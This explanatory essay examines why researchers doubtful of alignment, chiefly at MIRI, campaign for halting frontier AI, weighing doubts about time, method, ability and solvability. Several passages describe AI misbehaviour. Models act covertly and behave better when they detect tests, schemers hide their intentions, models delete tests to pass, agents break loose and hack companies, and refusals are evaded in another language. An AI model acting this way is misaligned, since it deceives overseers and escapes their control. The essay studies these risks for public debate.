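# Why people who doubt that AI alignment research can succeed still want frontier AI paused

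## Who doubts that alignment research can succeed, and what do they want stopped?

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Some of the people who helped found alignment research now expect it to fail, at least on AI companies' schedule. A few go further and think that humans of today's ability should not attempt it. These skeptics also campaign for governments to stop the development of more capable AI. This can look odd, because the usual argument for a pause is that it gives safety researchers time to catch up. The best known of these campaigners work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

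They fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans, and humanity as a whole, at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built such a system, but the leading companies are trying. MIRI, in *The Problem* (2024), describes the companies' stated goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can do, and is unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and the training runs that produce their successors. As Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, explained in Persuasion in June 2026, engineers grow these systems from enormous amounts of data in large data centres rather than writing them line by line. Alignment is hard partly because the systems' internal workings are opaque even to their developers, so nobody can just inspect a system to find out what goals it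 has.

People who want to hold this process back ask for different things. A pause is any enforced, temporary stop to building more capable general AI, whatever its length. An indefinite halt is a pause with no end date, which governments would lift only once a stated condition (its exit condition) holds. A slowdown, which the industry now calls "pacing", lets development continue at a lower speed. Shapira's interview *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* contrasts a "speed dial" with a "pause button" and reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A strong slowdown comes close to a pause. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) treats the two as alternatives and thinks the world may well need "aggressive pacing or a pause" within 6 to 12 months.

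In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that the world would do well to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that society and alignment research could keep up. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) quoted this as good news and asked readers to press their political representatives for an international halt. But MIRI wants governments to halt development now and for a long time, whereas Anthropic endorsed only having the option to slow or pause it.

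### How MIRI came to ask for a halt

Bourgon (2023), in a *Written statement* to a US Senate forum, described MIRI's work as the study of the technical challenges in making smarter-than-human AI safe. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins had founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into the matter and decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. Bourgon (2024), as MIRI's new chief executive, recounted this history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* and explained why the institute was changing course again.

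From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built communities of people concerned with clear reasoning and risks to human survival. In 2013 it took up agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, beliefs and agency are, meant to apply to any capable mind. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to engineering-heavy research. Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there.

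MIRI spent the next two years regrouping. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that its new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of MIRI's later book, opens with that post. Even in these years, according to Bourgon, MIRI had much more hope for a technical solution than for an enforceable international agreement, whose difficulties he calls obvious.

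Yudkowsky (2023) took the case for a halt to a mass audience that March with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME magazine. He was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky said that six months would be better than nothing, but he had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. He also wrote that nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that is what it takes to reduce the risk from large training runs.

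The article allows that people could in principle survive building superintelligence. In a passage that Futurism quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that survival would take "precision and preparation and new scientific insights", and probably a kind of AI unlike today's. This matters because someone who thought the problem strictly unsolvable would have no reason to want the halt ever to end.

During 2023 MIRI reorganised itself around policy and communications, and Bourgon announced the change in January 2024. He attributed it partly to progress in AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023 the median MIRI researcher put artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability) nine years away. He also took modest encouragement from politics. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a one-sentence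 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but he chose it because every other plan he knew of looked even less likely to succeed. MIRI's case for turning to governments would therefore weaken if the prospects for technical research improved.

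### The three objectives, and when a halt may end

MIRI's 2024 strategy has three objectives. In policy, MIRI tries to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In communications, it supports that aim by spreading its view of the danger. It also continues a research "portfolio" that includes technical alignment work, although Bourgon expected research to rank below the other two objectives. If governments lack the will for a moratorium, MIRI's fallback is an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

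Bourgon also says governments should keep the halt in place until "humanity's state of knowledge and justified confidence about its understanding of relevant phenomena" is drastically different, and until people can secure these systems against malicious or incautious actors. He gives no date or test for this, and doesn't say who would decide. He acknowledges in a footnote that regulators may struggle to tell when it has become safe to go on. The same footnote includes a proposal from Soares that would avoid this problem by having researchers stop trying to build AGI and work instead on enhancing human cognition or on whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer). On this view, the risks of that work are far lower and it is clearer what success would look like.

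MIRI does not want the halt to last forever. Bourgon writes that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. MIRI's later statements also call for a very long halt with no fixed end date. In April 2024 Harlan Stewart, who runs its newsletter, wrote of braking "for a very long time", long enough for the world to find a realistic path forward. MIRI says on its home page that superintelligence must wait "for as long as necessary". The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Each of these describes conditions under which it would be safe to resume, but not how anyone would recognise them.

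### Disagreement inside MIRI

MIRI's staff differ in what they doubt about alignment research. In the main text of the *Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon says that MIRI has grown more pessimistic about whether alignment work "will have time to bear fruit" unless policy gives the field more time. MIRI repeated this concern about time in December 2024, writing that research, its own and everyone else's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". Someone whose only doubt is about time can want a pause for the ordinary reason, which is to let researchers finish the work.

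According to a footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability. They would first raise human intelligence, for instance by uploading (whole-brain emulation), and then leave alignment to these smarter people. A comment on the update quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he no longer believes this civilisation would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. On that view, a pause of a decade or two would do little to help alignment researchers at their present level of ability, so it would need another justification.

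Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed in another footnote with the decision to put research behind policy and communications. She accepted a short-term push on policy, but thought research was what MIRI did best over the medium to long term, and she wanted more empirical staff. She had in mind technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and the metrics behind them. She also expected more from persuading decision makers inside the AI companies than from substantial regulation within one to three years. Her dissent is about where MIRI can be useful and doesn't imply that she thinks alignment is close to being solved.

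A commenter who answered for MIRI in the comments on the update said that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares. The commenter also said that without the premise "we won't crack open alignment in time" they would be much less keen on government intervention. So for at least one person close to the organisation, the demand for a halt does depend on pessimism about research, and progress on alignment would weaken the case for it.

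### MIRI in 2025 and 2026

MIRI's budget reflects this shift. MIRI (2025) projected a budget of about $8 million for 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The research figure includes most of its governance work, and MIRI says it still supports only "a small amount" of technical alignment research in-house. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, these donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

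Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to the general public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. According to Albergotti's summary for Semafor, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025), they argue that AI companies build software they do not understand, in a way closer to alchemy than to science. Their thesis is narrower than the book's title, because they predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. The prediction would not cover superintelligence built after a halt that had changed the techniques or the understanding.

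Their policy position has stayed the same. According to the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI's objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and anything less would be insufficient. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares several courses that governments might take and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every one except an "Off Switch and Halt". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI broke loose in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. Those incidents are evidence that developers do not fully control their current systems, but weaker evidence about whether ten more years of research would fix that. MIRI has since published a further statement by Aaron Scher of its governance team, which Bourgon, Soares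 and Yudkowsky endorsed on the organisation's behalf.

Soares gave his own estimate in an interview published on 21 October 2026. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50 per cent, and has not paid into his pension for ten years, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. This personal judgement is high even among worried researchers. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* compares it with a figure of around 10 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology. Soares also said that he does not regard extinction as inevitable. He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems, but would like researchers to work on specialised ones, for cancer research or safer self-driving cars.

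### Groups with similar demands

The broadest coalition against superintelligence formed in autumn 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit its development. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and public figures of left and right. So mixed a group probably doesn't hold one opinion about alignment research. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supported the call, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He said it simply requires adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance that it will cause extinction. Under Russell's interpretation, researchers would have to show that they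 can supply such measures. The coalition therefore supports much of what MIRI demands, but its members need not share MIRI's pessimism about alignment research.

PauseAI, a protest movement whose UK branch called a march in London for 21 November 2026, is more hopeful about research than MIRI's leaders are. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, set out the case for a pause in 2023 with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform public debate about threats to human survival. They wanted governments to prohibit the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4, as measured by the computing power used in training. Companies passed that ceiling long ago, so the same rule would now be much more restrictive. Barten and Meindertsma criticise the companies' approach to alignment and point out that nobody can yet make even current systems reliably do what anyone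 wants. They also worry that humanity usually learns by trial and error and might get only one try at superintelligence. But they would end the pause once the technical problem is "decisively solved", along with others such as how to combine the differing values of different people. They describe alignment as an open scientific problem and never suggest that today's scientists are too limited to solve it.

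ControlAI's position is closer to MIRI's. In his Persuasion essay, Miotti calls for an international prohibition on superintelligence, with the United States banning it at home first, because there is "no technical solution in sight" that would keep humans in control of AI vastly more capable than themselves. His doubt is again about time, since he thinks capabilities are outrunning research, and he does not say that unenhanced humans could never solve the problem. He also gives a reason that does not depend on pessimism about the research: even if one brilliant scientist found a solution tomorrow, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it. Miotti does not say what would end the prohibition or what anyone should do with the extra time.

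## What exactly do the pessimists doubt?

People who expect alignment research to fail may doubt any of four things. Doubt about time is the view that researchers could solve alignment, but not before superintelligence arrives if AI development continues at its present pace. Doubt about method is the view that experiments on current models teach little about aligning a superintelligence. Doubt about ability is the view that people at today's level of intelligence cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems to work. Doubt about solvability is the view that nobody could ever align or control a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the first three views and reject the fourth.

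### Time

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He did not claim that any of these difficulties was impossible for "merely human science and engineering" to overcome, given 100 years and unlimited retries. He gave the example of neural networks, most of which for decades used sigmoids, fairly complicated functions that transmit the training signal badly through many layers. Researchers eventually got far better results with a much simpler function, the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Yudkowsky worries that alignment also has simple, robust solutions that a mature field would know, and that developers will build superintelligence before anyone finds them. A pause could give researchers the 100 years to look for them, but it could not give them unlimited retries.

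Some people hold this doubt but are fairly hopeful about the research itself. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares projects by the person-years they took and judges AI safety harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme. Its author thinks several older worries do not apply to large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, but guesses that the work is only 10 to 20 per cent done and will not be finished in time.

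Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, also thinks the outcome depends heavily on effort. According to Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*, he has written that political will for international coordination and large investment in safety could together reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent.

### Method

The doubt about method arises because engineers train AI systems rather than program them by hand. They run gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers step by step until the model's outputs score well, and then look at how the model behaves. But several different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training.

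*IABIED Book Review*, which assesses the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example from 2022. Researchers trained an AI to play a video game called CoinRun and rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected the coin. Its training scores could not have revealed this, because going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward.

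In CoinRun, the obvious remedy is to move the coin around during training. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers have no such remedy for superintelligence, because the situation that matters most is one in which the AI could overpower humanity. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, in the online supplement to their book, sets out the argument. In the period it calls Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so developers can run tests, see them fail and try again. After begins once the AI is strong enough that a serious failure would kill the people who might have learned from it. Developers must do all their testing Before, but their methods have to work After, on the "first critical try".

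The supplement compares this with making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country. One could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

Developers might get around this by tricking a weaker AI into believing it could seize power and training it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would only test an AI weak enough to fool, and that hearing about a weapon is different from having built one and understanding it in detail. Developers might instead study the AI's internal workings and predict what it would do if it really could seize power. But that prediction would rest on a theory of machine cognition that nobody had tested under the relevant conditions, and the AI's mind would probably change a good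 deal as it became superintelligent.

Yudkowsky defends the argument at greater length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), mostly with examples from engineering. One is the Mars Observer probe, which NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million. Its engineers had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment on the ground and knew all the relevant physics. NASA lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve and built up in the feed lines over eleven months in zero gravity, a condition that no test on Earth had reproduced.

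Yudkowsky uses another space example to question whether developers could correct mistakes later. The Viking 1 lander could receive software updates by radio. In 1982 ground control sent one to help with a failing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections. A mistake in a superintelligence could likewise break the mechanism its developers were relying on to fix it after launch.

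These cases show that a project can learn much from earlier tests and still fail on a fault that only real conditions expose, but they do not show how likely such a fault is in AI. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, by an alignment researcher, objects that the book dwells on reactor and spacecraft accidents and leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely.

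### Does gradual progress give more than one try?

Clara Collier made the best-known attack on the first-critical-try argument in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of the book for Asterisk magazine. Collier is worried about superintelligence herself, but she thinks the argument works only if a superintelligence would be so different from existing AI that we could learn nothing about it by studying existing AI. A sudden leap from subhuman to far superhuman ability might make that true, but she finds the book barely argues for such a leap.

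Collier also points out that recent progress, though fast, has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and Einstein's, but it has spent plenty of time in that range. She concludes that humanity will have more than one chance if progress stays continuous.

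Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not depend on a fast leap. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal by an alignment researcher who shares much of his outlook, tries to show why. According to the rebuttal, Yudkowsky considers current research insufficient, which is a weaker claim than that it is irrelevant. If there were time for only one mission to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, what engineers already knew about spacecraft would help, but they would still have only one attempt. Similarly, gradual progress would let people practise on weaker AIs. One that tried to take over and failed might teach them a lot, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

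Replying in the comments, Collier conceded she had been careless in tying the book to the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion. She still thought the book's case needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. She also questioned the rebuttal's assumption that any misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Taking over might require biological experiments that nobody can speed up much by thinking harder, so AI could exceed human experts over a wide range of ability and still be unable to defeat everyone. What people did during that period would then matter a lot. Her main complaint was that the book promises to show that current techniques will fail but only shows that they might. She said she would agree that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high.

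In his review for Lawfare, Kraus also could not see why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and the first AI strong enough to be a point of no return. The length of the transition makes a practical difference. In a discussion of MIRI's *The Problem*, one commenter judged that an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent.

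*A non-review* gives a more detailed reason for optimism. It predicts a long sequence of models, each slightly more capable than the last and trusted with slightly more. If models were developing a tendency to act covertly for their own ends, it would grow over several generations. It would go unnoticed only if the models hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The paper therefore predicts visible failures of increasing size long before one that could kill everyone. People might still explain them all away, but they would then have missed many chances to correct the problem, not just one.

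One commenter replied that even if AI moves continuously from Before to After, researchers would still have to generalise from one to the other. Another commenter, who broadly expects researchers to be able to study scheming AI in advance, described how that generalisation could fail. In this scenario, AI above some level of ability X can reliably hide its intentions, but AI can take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then catch and study schemers only below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they caught might also be unrepresentative, because they were bad at hiding. Researchers could therefore lack the crucial evidence even if progress were perfectly smooth. The scenario requires models to be patient and willing to let a later model take over in their place, and nobody knows whether future models will be like that.

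So far, the evidence on how far training carries over to new situations is mixed. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* cites research in which models that had learned to follow instructions on narrow tasks, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions about programming and in other languages. But a passage from the book, quoted in the exchange with Collier, says that companies trained their models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users were still getting around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. In these examples, instruction-following carried over to other languages better than refusal did.

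Collier's argument seriously weakens the book's case for certainty. If models improve gradually and fail visibly, developers have a chance to learn, and "everyone will die" becomes too strong. The argument is less effective against the doubt about method, because someone still has to decide, without a direct test, that methods which worked on weaker systems will work on one that could defeat humanity.

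### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have become much more confident in current methods. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. The lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

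Both bear on the doubt about method, and the reasoning behind them matters more than the numbers. In the 2010s many researchers expected advanced AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, as game-playing systems did, and could not see how such a system would pick up human values. Language models instead learn first from vast amounts of human writing, and Garriga-Alonso thinks this teaches them to understand human values fairly well. He also rejects the first-critical-try argument. New models cost a lot of money and improve relatively slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next has so far been smooth. He therefore expects no single model to gain a decisive advantage, which would let developers fail many times and learn from it.

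On the point about values, Yudkowsky replies that he expects any superintelligence to understand what people want. He thinks the problem has always been that it probably wouldn't care. The evidence that models understand human values therefore removes an old worry, but it doesn't settle whether they will act on those values when they have the power not to. The two researchers' new estimates are judgements, which depend on progress staying as smooth as it has been.

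Researchers inside the companies are more guarded. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, values the chance to improve safeguards with each new model, but he told Transformer that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem, and that nobody has yet seen how well present methods will work on it. Greenblatt has found that basic methods for overseeing stronger AI with weaker AI work better than he expected, but he thinks much of this will break down once models are far beyond human ability. All three describe the gap between Before and After, but they do not share MIRI's conclusion about it.

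Experimental evidence that models can recognise tests also directly supports the doubt about method. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to prevent covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and they misbehaved less when they thought so. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. This is a mild form of the problem with Bob, though the study does not show whether better tests are possible.

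The debate over *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a critical look back at Yudkowsky's list, centred on whether developers' methods can keep up as models become more capable. The post argues that developers only have to manage one step at a time, such as from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and don't need methods from the time of GPT-3 to work on GPT-5.4. A commenter replied that Anthropic's own system cards and risk reports show that its justified confidence in its models' alignment is falling. Anthropic's checks for hidden misalignment rely heavily on showing that a model lacks the skills to hide it, which is harder with more capable models. Another participant countered that current models less often delete tests to make a program pass, so developers evidently can correct bad behaviour they can see.

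*A non-review* asks whether any evidence would change a pessimist's mind. One commenter answered that their expectations would shift substantially if a model almost never failed safety tests within its abilities, or if humans completely understood the inner workings of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards. However, the commenter said that neither would probably change their overall view.

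### Ability

The doubt about ability is that if researchers produced a theory that seemed to solve alignment, they would not know whether to believe it. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that when people of present-day intelligence think they have solved alignment, their belief is not strong evidence that they have. Elsewhere in the supplement, they write that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right, a line that Kraus quotes and finds rather bold.

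They compare today's researchers with alchemists, and the book's chapter on the companies' plans is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science". Turning lead into gold is possible, since nuclear physicists can do it by knocking particles out of lead atoms. The alchemists didn't know how, but they were "reliably fooled" into thinking they did, even though knowing should in principle feel different from merely believing that one knows. Scientists still become attached to their theories and give them up only after repeated failures, if at all. This usually does little harm because experiments correct the error and the scientist survives, but with superintelligence the correction would come too late.

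The supplement also has an example in which the scientists are very good. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Physicists have just discovered Newtonian mechanics, which has made excellent predictions in a thousand areas, and they want to launch. The theory breaks down at the speeds required, and the only warnings are small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would have to refuse the launch because of that discrepancy, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a realistic regulator could tell that refusing was right. They say this is partly why they have little hope in an international project to build superintelligence and want humanity to back off from the problem.

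Collier disputes the history, writing that alchemical texts were "painfully specific" about procedure and that Isaac Newton the alchemist reads much like Isaac Newton the physicist. She adds in the comments that alchemists were also interested in general principles and seem to have been no more arrogant than other scholars of the time. Yudkowsky grants in a footnote to *Irretrievability* that alchemists had many observations and recipes that worked. His point is that they did not know why the recipes worked or which new ones would. Collier is persuasive about the alchemists' tone, but Newton's case arguably helps the pessimists, since one of the most capable people in history pursued alchemy seriously without finding out that it could not make gold.

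The evidence for this doubt is still thin. Scientists have often believed wrong theories, but engineers have also gotten difficult things right the first time, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. They attribute those successes to robust tools and strong predictive theories, which AI researchers lack. That explanation fits the doubt about method just as well. If good theory made the difference, people of ordinary ability might succeed once they had it. None of the findings from 2025 and 2026 tests this, because no one has proposed a complete solution for researchers to judge.

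### Solvability

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further than MIRI. In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he argues that nobody has shown that humans can control a superintelligence and that there are good reasons to think they cannot. People cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do, since anyone who could would be as intelligent as the agent. Any explanation of its decisions simple enough for people to follow will leave something out. Nobody can fully verify a system that keeps learning and modifying itself. Yampolskiy thinks no amount of research will remove these limits.

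Being unpredictable may not make an AI uncontrollable. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's moves but can predict that it will win. Similarly, people might have good reason to trust a superintelligence's goals without being able to foresee how it will achieve them. Yampolskiy's arguments are more convincing against guaranteed, complete control than against alignment that is good enough for humanity to survive.

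MIRI's leaders do not accept Yampolskiy's conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement that alignment "does not look to us like it is fundamentally unsolvable", but that humans are nowhere near solving it. Stuart Russell said in December 2025 that he thinks safe, aligned AI is possible. He does not expect companies to build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors.

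## What is a pause worth to someone who expects research to fail?

When MIRI published its communications strategy in May 2024, one reader replied, "You want to shut down AI to give more time… for what?" The reader called the missing item X and argued that what matters is how fast X moves compared with AI. Slowing AI or speeding up X would improve that ratio, but it is hard to say which is more efficient until someone names X. MIRI does not name it in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. It states only, in a footnote, that humanity should build smarter-than-human systems once it knows how to do so safely.

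Another participant replied by quoting Gretta Duleba, the MIRI communications manager who wrote the post. Duleba hoped that with only a little more time, "we might get various forms of human cognitive enhancement working", and that the smarter humans could then make faster progress on alignment. The first reader was glad to see a specific idea and suggested that MIRI might have access to people who could speed up such projects.

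Yudkowsky and Soares have since given much the same answer. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call enhancement the most promising of many possible uses of a shutdown and recommend that humanity explore several paths that do not involve AI. Other readers of the 2024 post suggested other uses for a pause. One expected natural selection to raise the abilities of the most capable people over a few centuries. Another wanted to make cleverer use of existing AI systems, which are still far from fully exploited.

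The right use of a pause depends on why a person expects alignment research to fail. If they doubt only that there is enough time, the pause can go to alignment research itself, which is already under way. If they doubt that humans are capable of solving the problem, the pause has to go first to something that produces more capable people.

Human enhancement is worth much less if it comes after superintelligence. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Carl Shulman (2023) accepted that enhancement could help with alignment if it were available at scale before AGI, but he doubted that the available methods would deliver much by then. He also thought that enhanced humans could keep up with AGI for no more than a few weeks or months, so their main value would be in making better early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI.

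### A race between two arrivals

To model the reader's point about relative speed, suppose that superintelligence arrives at a constant rate of a per year and X at a constant rate of x per year. The chance that X comes first is then X's share of the combined rate, x/(x + a).

The numbers that follow are illustrations, not forecasts. If a = 0.2 and x = 0.02, the average wait is five years for superintelligence and fifty years for X, so X has a 9 per cent chance of coming first. Slowing AI tenfold makes the two rates equal and raises that chance to 50 per cent, but so does speeding up X tenfold. In this version of the model, there is no special reason to prefer a pause, and people should do whichever is easier.

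But some remedies would take many years no matter how much anyone spends on them. A genetically enhanced child, for example, has to grow up before doing any research. This minimum wait is the lead time, L, during which superintelligence could arrive but X could not. The chance that superintelligence does not arrive within L years is exp(−aL), so the chance that X comes first becomes exp(−aL) × x/(x + a). The table compares X with no lead time and with a 20-year lead time.

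| | Chance that X comes first, no lead time | Chance that X comes first, 20-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| No pause (a = 0.2, x = 0.02) | 9% | 0.2% |
| X ten times faster | 50% | 0.9% |
| AI ten times slower | 50% | 34% |
| Both | 91% | 61% |

X's 20-year lead time breaks this symmetry. Without a pause, there is less than a 2 per cent chance that superintelligence takes more than 20 years to arrive, so even if X were certain to arrive the day its lead time ended, superintelligence would come first more than 98 per cent of the time. Slowing AI tenfold raises X's maximum chance of arriving first to 67 per cent. That maximum falls exponentially with the rate of AI progress multiplied by the lead time, and speeding up X after its lead time doesn't change it, so the longer a remedy takes to get started, the stronger the case for slowing AI.

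Pursuing several remedies at once, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, helps less than finding one with a shorter lead time. Without a pause, five independent remedies, each with x = 0.02 and a 20-year lead time, would together have only a 0.6 per cent chance. Cutting L from 20 years to 10 raises a single remedy's chance from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, a bigger gain than from speeding up its progress tenfold after the lead time.

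The reader's challenge has a good answer if X is something like human enhancement, but a weaker one if X is ordinary alignment research, which has no obvious lead time. Someone whose only doubt is about time should see more money for researchers and slower AI progress as closer substitutes.

The model is simplified. It assumes constant rates, so superintelligence, if it has not already arrived, is as likely to arrive next year as in any later year. If developers were instead on a fairly predictable path to superintelligence in about five years, the chance of 20 years without it would be even smaller if there were no pause. The model also treats X as sufficient, although enhanced researchers would still have to solve alignment. Finally, it assumes the two rates are independent, but a pause that also stopped the kinds of AI that help biologists would slow X down.

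A pause is also unlikely to work like a permanent tenfold slowdown. Governments might instead stop AI completely for a fixed period, after which it resumes at the old rate. With the same 20-year lead time, a 10-year stop would give X a 1 per cent chance of coming first, a 20-year stop 9 per cent and a 30-year stop 26 per cent. A pause therefore achieves little if it ends well before the remedy can begin to work. Real halts might also weaken over time, and AI could advance faster than before once a halt ended. Either would lower these chances.

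### Years lived before a catastrophe

Delay could be worth something even if alignment research never succeeds. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists objections she had heard to slowing AI, including that you will "probably just die a few years later" anyway. Grace suspects that this objection reflects a bad mental habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all.

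Slowing AI can add many years to a person's life even if nobody solves alignment. If superintelligence is certain to kill everyone when it arrives, someone who would otherwise expect to live another 40 years can expect only about four at the arrival rate of 0.2 a year used above. At a tenth of that rate, they can expect about 22 years, a gain of about 18.

This benefit is greatest for the most pessimistic. Someone who is sure that superintelligence means death gains from every year of delay, whereas someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent sees a pause mostly as a delay to something good. The benefit matters less to people whose main concern is the very long-run future. To them, eighteen more years for the present population is a small gain if humanity then goes extinct anyway, so they value a pause almost entirely for the chance that X arrives.

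### What waiting costs

A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20 per cent, assuming no global pause, and guessed that AI would most likely be very good for people alive today. The commenter was therefore much more hesitant than MIRI to shut everything down. If safe advanced AI could cure diseases and slow ageing, a delay would let some people die who could have been saved.

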